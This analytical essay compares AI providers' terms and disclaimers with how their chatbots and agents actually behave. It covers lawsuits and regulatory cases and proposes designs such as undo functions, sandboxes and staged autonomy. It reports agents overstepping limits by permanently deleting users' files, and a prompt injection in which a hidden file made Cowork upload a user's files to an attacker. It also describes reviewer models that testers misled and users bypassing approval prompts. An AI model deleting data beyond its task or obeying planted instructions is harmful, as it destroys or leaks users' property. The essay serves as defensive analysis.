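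In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued before the Civil Resolution Tribunal that it was not liable for what its chatbot had told Moffatt, a customer. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. He found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that customers need not check one part of a website against another. He ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, of which C$650.88 was damages and the rest was interest and fees.

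Rivers's reasoning conflicts with AI providers' terms that require users to check a chatbot's answers. It is odd for a company to offer a chatbot to answer customers' questions and then require customers to look up the answers elsewhere. But the decision doesn't establish that a disclaimer would have failed. Air Canada relied on its conditions of carriage without producing the relevant part, so Rivers did not have to decide whether those conditions protected the airline.

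The tribunal handles small claims in British Columbia, and its decisions do not bind other courts. Steve Hedley, a legal academic, called it "a low-level decision" with rather superficial analysis (Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*). The result was still sensible. OpenAI has a better reason to warn users than Air Canada did, because Air Canada was speaking about its own fares, while OpenAI has no special knowledge of most subjects people ask ChatGPT about.

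### ChatGPT's terms and legal advice

Since 29 October 2025, OpenAI's policy has forbidden "tailored advice that requires a license" unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. ChatGPT still drafts contracts on request. Lawyers interviewed for Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* (2025) disagreed about how much the wording protects OpenAI. Anthony Davis thought it would make malpractice claims harder, because such claims normally require an agreement to give legal advice. Oliver Roberts was unsure that the wording would protect OpenAI enough, though he thought the company might be able to countersue a user who broke the rule.

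*Nippon Life v. OpenAI* tests whether OpenAI's terms protect it from a claim by someone who is not a party to them. Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability claim with Nippon Life in January 2024 and later wanted to reopen it. According to the insurer, ChatGPT agreed that her lawyer had "gaslit" her, so she dismissed him and used the chatbot to write more than 60 court filings, one of which cited a nonexistent case. Nippon Life is suing OpenAI for $10.3 million, alleging that it interfered with the settlement, helped her abuse the courts and practised law without a licence.

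RTÉ's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit* reports that OpenAI replied that ChatGPT is not a lawyer and that users agree not to treat its output as a substitute for professional advice. That agreement is a weak defense against Nippon Life, which never agreed to it. OpenAI's stronger argument is that Dela Torre had the right to represent herself, chose what to file, and was accountable to the judge for her filings.

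The October change could help either side. Nippon Life alleges that OpenAI's terms allowed legal advice until then, and treats the change as evidence that OpenAI knew about the danger. But Bloomberg Government reported that OpenAI had mostly reworded an existing policy. If so, the change is weak evidence that OpenAI was suddenly admitting the danger, though the older policy would suggest that OpenAI had foreseen it for longer.

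Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* argues that the case is really about a defective product. Under this argument, OpenAI should have built in refusals instead of adding a prohibition to its terms, because it promoted ChatGPT's ability to pass the bar exam and so could expect people to rely on it in legal disputes. This is persuasive on foreseeability, but Nippon Life lost only money, so the economic loss rule could defeat a product liability claim. Automatic refusals would also leave people who can't afford a lawyer with less help.

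*Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) accuses OpenAI of inconsistency for praising ChatGPT as a tool that widens access to justice and then describing it as software that predicts words. Kalish also notes that Nippon Life relied on an Illinois law about unlicensed individuals rather than a newer one, from 1917, that specifically bars corporations from providing legal services. The case was still pending in October 2026, and OpenAI could win on the narrow question of which statute applies, without any ruling on its terms.

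### The Federal Trade Commission and fine print

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, can act against deceptive advertising regardless of what customers agreed to. Under its 1983 policy on deception, the FTC considers the overall impression an advertisement makes on a reasonable consumer. Accurate fine print does not make up for a misleading headline, because many people will see only the headline.

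The FTC took action against DoNotPay, which sold subscriptions to "the world's first robot lawyer" while stating on its website that it was not a law firm. The FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether its chatbot's work was as good as a human lawyer's. An order that became final in February 2025 required DoNotPay to pay $193,000 and notify past subscribers, and it bars the company from claiming without evidence that its service performs like a real lawyer. DoNotPay settled, so no court ruled on the allegations.

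A company that advertises a "tax adviser in your pocket" should expect the same treatment if the product can't do a tax adviser's job. A line in the terms telling users to seek professional advice would not change what the slogan led them to believe.

The FTC has been more cautious about products that merely make misuse possible. In 2024 it imposed an order on Rytr, whose writing assistant could produce detailed fake reviews, but it set the order aside in December 2025. The agency now objects to punishing a company just because customers could misuse its tool. A company's own misleading claims are therefore the clearer target for enforcement.

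State officials and private customers can bring similar claims under state law. In March 2026, Meta was ordered to pay $375 million in New Mexico for misleading consumers about the safety of its platforms, according to Stanford Law School's *Architectural Negligence*. Florida's attorney general has sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over ChatGPT, and Calvert expects other plaintiffs to copy that lawsuit whether or not it succeeds (*Why Regulate Chatbots?*, 2026). A federal judge has allowed part of a customer lawsuit over how Anthropic advertised Claude's usage limits to proceed, finding the advertising "plausibly misleading" (Law360, *Anthropic Can't Ditch Ad Fight Over Claude Usage Rates*).

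### The Food and Drug Administration and "not for diagnosis"

Whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) treats a chatbot as a medical device depends on its intended use, and the maker can't settle that question by writing "not for diagnosis". Under its rule on intended use, the agency looks for objective evidence of the maker's intent, which can include labels, advertisements, employees' statements, the product's design and the circumstances of its sale.

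The notice on ChatGPT Health and the examples about preparing for appointments support OpenAI's case that the product has a permitted purpose. But customers can connect their medical records, and OpenAI announced at the launch that more than 230 million people ask ChatGPT about health and wellness every week, as *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* notes. Many of those questions may be about diet or exercise, so the number doesn't show that OpenAI intends to diagnose anybody. A feature that read a patient's blood results and named the likely disease would be much stronger evidence of that intent.

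The FDA took a similar view of WHOOP, which makes fitness bands. WHOOP described its blood-pressure feature as a wellness tool, but the FDA warned in July 2025 that estimating blood pressure was inherently linked to diagnosing high or low blood pressure. In January 2026 the agency relaxed its guidance and accepted some blood-pressure estimates as wellness features. Companies now have more freedom than the warning suggested because the FDA changed its policy, not because of how WHOOP described its feature.

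The exemption for software that supports clinicians does not cover advice to patients, so ChatGPT Health lacks OpenAI's strongest protection for its healthcare customers. Patients can't sue under the federal law on medical devices, so a finding that the chatbot was an unauthorised device would not compensate anyone. They would have to sue under state law, as the parents of a woman with epilepsy did in October 2026. The parents allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medicine that controlled their daughter's seizures, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. If the conversations contain such a schedule, they will be hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that it does not intend ChatGPT for treatment.

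### Where disclaimers work

A disclaimer is most useful when it accurately describes the product. LegalZoom, which prepares legal documents, states at the start of its terms that it is not a law firm. That is consistent with a 2014 decision by South Carolina's Supreme Court, which found that the company was not practising law because it only helped customers fill in forms with their own answers.

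Accurate warnings can even help a company against someone who never agreed to them. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that Mark Walters, a radio host, had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI, partly because the journalist had seen warnings that ChatGPT could be wrong and did not believe the story. The warnings were evidence of how a reasonable reader would understand the answer. They would have helped much less if the journalist had believed the accusation and published it.

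Warnings are also useful when a product has a limit that users can't see. A maker might tell customers, just before they connect an online photo library, that its agent cannot restore anything it deletes there. A customer who reads this can copy her photos first. If she ignores it, the maker has good evidence that she was partly at fault, especially if its records show when the warning appeared and what she clicked.

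Businesses that understand a risk can divide it sensibly by contract. A hospital and a software company might agree that the company will pay for faults in its program and the hospital for mistakes by its staff, and each can insure its own share. Courts have little reason to interfere with such an agreement, as long as nobody uses it against a patient who did not agree to it.

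## Design and policy choices that bring the two into line

An accurate warning can help a provider in court, but engineers who design dangerous machinery treat warnings as a last resort. The EU's 2023 Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers first to remove or reduce hazards through design, then to protect people from the hazards that remain, and finally to inform users about any risk that is left. The AI Act sets a similar order for high-risk systems, and the maker of an agent outside that category could follow it voluntarily.

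The order reflects how easily each measure fails. A machinery standard from ISO (2003), the international standards body, explains that features built into a machine usually stay effective, while guards can fail and users may not follow instructions. NIOSH's *Hierarchy of Controls*, from the American institute for workplace safety research, ranks five measures from most to least effective: eliminating a hazard, substituting something less dangerous, engineering controls such as barriers, administrative controls such as training, and protective equipment. It adds that elimination and substitution may be the simplest and cheapest options during development.

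On this scale, moving files to a recycle bin instead of erasing them is a substitution, and a sandbox is an engineering control. A permission prompt works only if somebody reads it, so although it resembles a barrier, it is closer to an administrative control, like a rule that workers must inspect a machine before switching it on.

### Access limited to the task

Companies often give an agent every permission its role might need. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, tested a way to narrow an agent's permissions for each task. A small language model read tasks from an invented company with six departments and predicted which of 15 permissions each task required, such as reading a database or sending external email.

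Noyan weighted the permissions by how dangerous they were. Limiting agents to their department's permissions removed 27.9% of the weighted exposure, and adding the prediction for each task raised this to 84.4%. But in 21 of the 100 test tasks, the agent lost at least one permission it needed, so it would have had to stop or ask for more. Noyan had decided beforehand that this should happen in fewer than 10% of tasks. The 84.4% also slightly overstates the benefit, because it counts wrongly withheld permissions as reduced exposure.

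*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends judging authorization systems on wrongful refusals, delays and the burden on users, as well as on the attacks they prevent. This is sensible because a system judged only on preventing attacks could get a perfect score by giving the agent no permissions.

Developers can also train an agent to use less authority. Tu and Tu (2026), in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, trained a small model on 1,500 tasks and reduced its excess-authority error rate from 4.56% to 0.79%. Training changes what an agent tends to do, but it doesn't stop the agent from using a permission it still has.

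Neither approach helps much if the agent can find stronger credentials, as PocketOS's agent did. Companies also have to keep those credentials out of any file the agent can read.

### Deletion that users can undo

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts agents' actions by how far a user can reverse them. Some actions change nothing. Others make changes that the user can reverse exactly, that a further step can put right at a known cost, that take outside help or unlimited effort to reverse, or that nobody can reverse. The class depends on the circumstances as well as the action. A user can reverse an edit to a private file if the software saved the earlier version, but a backup cannot recall a file that the agent has emailed to a stranger.

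Undoing an agent's edit can also destroy other people's work. Waghmare and Sufi let an agent edit a file, added later changes from someone else, and then restored the snapshot from before the agent's edit. This erased the later changes in all eight tests that included them. Another method, which compared the versions to remove only the agent's edit, kept the later changes when they were in a separate paragraph. When both edits affected the same line, it left the decision to a person.

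OpenDev, the coding agent in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026), saves a file's contents before each change and lets the user undo changes with one command. These saved copies cover only changes the agent makes through its own tools, so OpenDev also takes a snapshot of the project at every step that modifies files. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory and other data between sessions, found a way to roll back changes in only 27 of 435 works.

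An undo function can also be narrower than customers expect. Railway's 48-hour delay covers deleting a storage volume. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a thread on Railway's forum, a children's science education business asked for the kind of rescue PocketOS had received. A reply explained that the two cases were very different because PocketOS's agent had deleted the whole volume through Railway's API, whereas a command inside the database had deleted this customer's data.

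Reversibly deleted files still take up storage, and sometimes the user wants a file permanently gone. Someone who asks an agent to delete a scan of her passport before she sells her laptop would not want the buyer to find it in the recycle bin. The agent therefore needs a way to delete files permanently, but permanent deletion should be a separate action that the user has to request.

### Copies and test systems the agent cannot damage

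Backups need to be out of the agent's reach, as Baude's Dropbox copies were. Railway offers point-in-time recovery, which copies a database's record of changes to a separate storage bucket and lets the customer restore the database to any moment in the period covered. This helps when an accident happens many hours after the last ordinary backup.

A reported case from February 2026 closely resembles the one with the photo folder. According to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1441*, the venture capitalist Nick Davidov asked Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, to organise his wife's desktop and delete temporary Office files. He said it deleted a folder with about 15 years of family photographs. NDTV's *I Nearly Had A Heart Attack* puts the number of photographs at more than 15,000 and reports that the deletion bypassed the Trash.

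Apple's support staff helped Davidov recover the photographs through iCloud. Apple's *Recover deleted files on iCloud.com* says that users can recover deleted files for 30 days, unless they have permanently removed them. If the family had not noticed the loss for six weeks, the copies would probably have been gone.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a folder setting for Cowork that lets the agent read and write files but not delete them. This setting would have prevented the deletion of the photographs, but it would also have stopped the agent from deleting temporary files, which Davidov had asked it to do. An agent that could delete files only by moving them to the Trash would have suited him better.

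Software companies, now including Replit, use separate test systems for the same reason, but a test copy protects live files only if it doesn't link to them. In the September deletion of 48,218 files, the test copy contained 614 links to the developer's live files, according to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA. Claude deleted about 55,550 files, though the developer wanted to delete only about 7,300. Ten earlier tasks in the same project had finished without trouble.

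A program can stop an agent from following a link to somewhere it isn't allowed to go by working out where the link leads before checking permission, as Anthropic recommends for shared folders. Keeping separate systems consistent also takes work. Tests with invented records may miss a fault that real records would reveal, but copying real records gives the company another set of private data to protect.

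### Spending limits

An agent that can pay for things needs a limit on its total spending as well as on each purchase, because an agent with a $100 limit per purchase can still place forty $90 orders. A prepaid card is a simple way to cap the total.

OpenAI's spending controls for workspace agents mostly limit the cost of running the agents, not what the agents spend on purchases. Companies can cap the credits that a workspace or a role uses to run agents, but as of April 2026, OpenAI offered no separate cap for a single agent. Administrators can also restrict the values that an agent sends to a connected app, which might let them set a maximum payment if the app has a field for the amount.

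A spending limit caps how much a mistake can cost but doesn't make mistakes less likely. It can also block a legitimate purchase, such as flights for a family of five, until the user raises the limit.

### Prompts for consequential actions

Every prompt takes some of the user's attention, so it makes sense to save prompts for actions with serious consequences. Choosing those actions is harder than it sounds. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 2,158 recorded agent runs and counted how often different rules would have paused the agent. These included 1,209 ordinary runs and 29 runs in which the researchers could identify the action that completed a simulated attack.

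Asking only about severe actions produced 1,087 prompts in the ordinary runs and paused 9 of the 29 attacks. Asking about every change produced 1,895 prompts and paused 18. Waghmare and Sufi's rule requires asking about actions that are hard to reverse and any step that could send out data the agent has read. It produced 1,904 prompts and paused all 29 attacks.

The rule that required the fewest confirmations therefore avoided about 43% of the interruptions but missed most of the attacks. Waghmare and Sufi's rule depended on treating visits to web pages as possible leaks. Without that assumption, it caught no more attacks than requiring confirmation for every change. The replay also counts only pauses, so it does not show whether anyone would have refused. For a customer to recognize when to refuse, the prompt has to describe the consequence. "Permanently delete 3,200 photographs that have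 no backup" makes that much easier than the text of a command does.

A provider can also have a second AI model review some actions before they run, instead of asking the user to approve them. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* reports that OpenAI's reviewer blocked 90.3% of simulated actions that went dangerously beyond what the user wanted, though testers found ways to mislead it. Users still need a way to reverse the mistakes that get through.

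### Full access inside a sandbox

Full access is reasonable inside a sandbox that contains nothing the user would mind losing. Sandboxing also reduces interruptions. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that it cut permission prompts by 84% in the company's internal use of Claude Code.

Anthropic explains that a sandbox must limit access to both files and the network. An agent with an open network connection could send private files to an attacker, and one with unrestricted access to files could change the system and escape the sandbox.

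Even a sandbox with both limits can leak data. Anthropic describes an attack on Cowork that an outsider reported. Cowork's sandbox allowed connections to Anthropic's servers because the product can't work without them. A malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and the key to an attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's other files to that account. The sandbox allowed the upload because it checked only which server the files were going to, not whose account would receive them.

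Isolation also has drawbacks. Cowork first ran entirely inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer within the real one, so the whole product was unusable whenever the virtual machine failed to start. Companies also complained that their security software could not monitor what the agent was doing inside it. Anthropic doesn't support Claude Code's sandbox directly on Windows, where two of the reported deletions happened. To use the sandbox, Windows users have to run Claude Code inside a Linux environment, which is easy enough for many programmers but a lot to ask of someone who wants to tidy their desktop.

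### More prompts or an undo function

The maker of the folder-tidying agent could ask for approval before every deletion, or it could let customers undo deletions. A simple formula helps to compare the two:

Expected loss = tasks × error rate × share of errors not caught × share not recoverable × value lost

Suppose customers give the agent a million tidying tasks a year, and in one task out of 2,000 it tries to delete files they want to keep. That makes 500 mistakes a year, and with the prompts off, nobody catches them in time. In one case out of five, the customer has no other copy and loses files worth $2,000. The expected loss is 1,000,000 × 1/2,000 × 1 × 0.2 × $2,000, or $200,000 a year.

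These inputs are invented. The figure for the prompts comes from Yan's experiment, in which 12 of the 34 people who decided on every action (about 35%) approved the permanent deletion of a timesheet. An undo function is assumed to reduce the share of unrecoverable errors from 20% to 2%, rather than to zero, because a few customers would notice the loss too late.

| Design | Not caught | Not recoverable | Expected loss per year |
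|---|---|---|---|
| No prompts, permanent deletion | 100% | 20% | $200,000 |
| Prompt before every deletion | 35% | 20% | $70,000 |
| Undo function, no prompts | 100% | 2% | $20,000 |
| Prompts and undo function | 35% | 2% | $7,000 |

On these numbers, the undo function is clearly better, and adding prompts would save only another $13,000. The prompts would also interrupt customers in the many tasks where the agent had made no mistake. For prompts alone to match the undo function, customers would have to catch 90% of the bad deletions. If they missed about 86% of them, as Anthropic's testers did with dangerous commands, prompts alone would leave a loss of about $173,000.

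But the result depends on how well the undo function works. If 10% of the mistakes still couldn't be undone, perhaps because the agent could also empty the recycle bin, the loss would be $100,000 and prompts would be the better choice. The maker could test this by deleting files in every way its agent can and trying to restore them.

The formula also treats the inputs as independent, which they may not be. Customers who turn off prompts may be less likely to keep backups. An undo function might encourage people to give the agent riskier jobs. But even if they gave it twice as many tasks, the expected loss would rise only to $40,000.

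An undo function can't reverse some mistakes, such as the agent sending the photographs to the wrong person. Prompts are much more useful there, and the maker can have the agent ask before sending files without interrupting users too often if it no longer asks about every deletion.

### Autonomy matched to evidence

The owner of the photographs turned off the prompts after a few weeks of good results. If the agent made a bad deletion once in 2,000 tasks, it would have a 97.5% chance of completing 50 tasks without one. She therefore learned almost nothing about the risk from those weeks, whereas the maker could learn a great deal from a million tasks. That is a good reason for the maker to decide when an agent should get more freedom, at least in the default settings.

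One way to bring a product's uses and its terms into line is to loosen supervision in stages. For example, a clinic testing an AI system that prescribes acne treatments might have a physician approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, review the decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then check only a weekly sample.

Each stage may include too few patients to reveal rare errors. If the system made a serious error with one patient in 1,000, there would be about a 61% chance that none of the first 500 patients experienced one. Such a trial would be easier to defend if the system could choose only from a short list of topical treatments, because a mistake with one of them would probably do less harm than a mistake with a heart drug. An agent's maker could combine stages with limits on riskier actions by letting the agent move files unsupervised from the start but delete them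 unsupervised only after many supervised tasks.

An agent may also change after it has passed. A company that replaces the underlying model should repeat at least some of the supervised stage, because the old results came from a different product.

Providers can also match access to the type of user. Anthropic gave Claude Code permission prompts because its users are programmers, most of whom can read a command and judge its risk. It gave Cowork a firmer boundary because office workers generally can't. This seems fairer than the consumer terms, which call for the same vigilance from everyone.

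Anthropic divides access to its most capable model in a similar way. In April 2026, it judged an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, too dangerous to release. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announces two versions of the same underlying model. Fable is generally available and has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

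A security company can therefore get help with legitimate work that the safeguards might block for the general public. But an employer's field is only a rough guide to how carefully its staff will behave, and an independent researcher may have a good reason to use Mythos but no organisation to apply through. These rules are also about dangerous knowledge, so they do little to prevent accidents. For example, a biologist with every credential Anthropic could ask for may still lose photographs she hasn't backed up.

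### A release check for the documents

Even a company that adds safer features needs to compare its product with its terms to bring the two into line. Before each release, it could list every use the product offers, with the default setting, the advertising claims and the clause that covers each use. Where these conflict, the company should change the feature, the claim or the clause.

The table applies this check to three hypothetical products and to the UK terms for Claude Pro.

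| Offered use | Default | Sales claim | Clause | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying a photo folder | Prompts on; deletion is permanent | Handles everyday chores | Customer must review every action | Feature: move deleted files to the recycle bin |
| Paying invoices | Automatic payment is off, but one switch turns it on | Saves time on bookkeeping | Customer must review each payment | Feature and clause: pay known suppliers up to a limit, and require review above it |
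| Answering tax questions | Available to everyone | "The tax adviser in your pocket" | Output is not tax advice | Claim: advertise help with understanding tax forms |
| Using Claude Pro for work in the UK | Available to subscribers | Web menu lists business tools | No commercial or business use | Clause: exclude business losses, but allow the use |

The right change depends on why the product and its terms conflict. If the product does something dangerous that customers don't need, the company should change the feature. If the use is valuable and the product handles it safely, the company should update the clause. If the product can't do what its advertising promises, the company should withdraw the promise.

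Someone has to be able to delay the release, or the check will become another form to fill in. Lawyers and engineers need to do the check together, because lawyers may not know that a setting has moved from off to on, and engineers may never have read the terms. The company should also repeat the check whenever a default changes. For instance, when Anthropic made automatic review the default in Claude Code, it could have told consumers in the same update what they still had to confirm and when.

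The list should also record what customers do. If half of them turn off a prompt within a month, a clause that relies on the prompt does not describe how those customers use the product. Counts of restored files and reversed payments would show whether accidents became less frequent after the wording changed.

### Accepting liability for endorsed uses

A company that endorses a use in its terms and recommends it in its advertising should be willing to pay when the product does that job badly. OpenAI already does this for a defined risk by indemnifying business customers against copyright claims, provided they leave its safety features on. The maker of the folder agent could similarly promise to pay, say, up to $2,000 if the agent permanently deleted files in a folder the customer had asked it to tidy, as long as the customer had kept the default protections.

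With the invented figures above, losses across a million tasks come to $20,000 with the undo function, or two cents per task, and twenty cents per task without it. The promise would therefore give the maker a direct financial reason to build the undo function and keep it working.

Some customers would claim for files they never had. The agent could reduce this by recording the name, size and date of everything it deletes, in a place where neither it nor the customer can alter the record. The record would not prove what a photograph was worth, so the company might offer a fixed sum or the cost of professional recovery. Some customers would receive less than they lost, but most would still do better than if the company first denied all liability and only then applied a $100 cap.

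The conditions on compensation also need care, because a company could promise generous compensation and then exclude anyone who had used automatic approval, even though it advertises that setting as the main reason to buy the product. If the company endorses the setting, the promise should cover it. If it considers full access too risky to cover on an ordinary computer, it should offer full access only inside a sandbox.

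### Objections

Many of these measures would make agents less useful. In Noyan's test, about a fifth of the tasks lost a permission they needed, and a setting that blocks deletion is no use to someone who wants old files deleted. A business that runs thousands of tasks a day might reasonably accept an occasional loss in return for speed. But reduced usefulness is a better argument against extra prompts, which everyone notices, than against safer deletion through the recycle bin, which few users would notice.

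Some people will call the restrictions paternalistic. An adult can delete every file on her own computer without asking a software company, and she may resent an agent that refuses to do it. This objection is strong for skilled users who have built their own container and know the risks. It is weaker when the files belong to other people, as some of the photographs belonged to the owner's brother. It is also weaker when the restriction is only a default, since a maker can still offer permanent deletion to people who ask for it.

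Strict products may also drive users to work around the restrictions or switch to looser products. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* reports that a sizable minority of OpenAI's internal users had written rules allowing any command that begins with "python", which lets an agent do almost anything. One person had set Codex to automatically approve launching a second copy of itself with no restrictions. If OpenAI's own staff avoid approval prompts like this, customers with less training will probably do the same or switch to a competitor's product without them.

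This is a strong argument for measures that work without the user's cooperation, such as backups, which give users no reason to switch products. When a safeguard slows people down, a careful company may lose customers to a careless one. A legal minimum for all providers would reduce that disadvantage. It would not reach every free tool that people can download and modify, but most consumers will probably use whatever comes with a popular subscription.

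A company could also pass the release check by rewriting its terms to permit everything. The maker of the folder agent might delete the duty to review each action and explicitly allow unattended use. The terms would then match the product, but the agent would still erase as many photographs as before. The customer would be slightly better off because the maker could no longer blame her for failing to review, but the cap would still limit what she could recover.

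The check therefore needs to test safety as well as compare documents. Before a company endorses unattended tidying, it should have to show that the expected loss is acceptable, using its own records rather than invented inputs. Accepting liability would make it more expensive to change only the terms, because a company that endorsed a use without making it safer would have to pay for the resulting losses.
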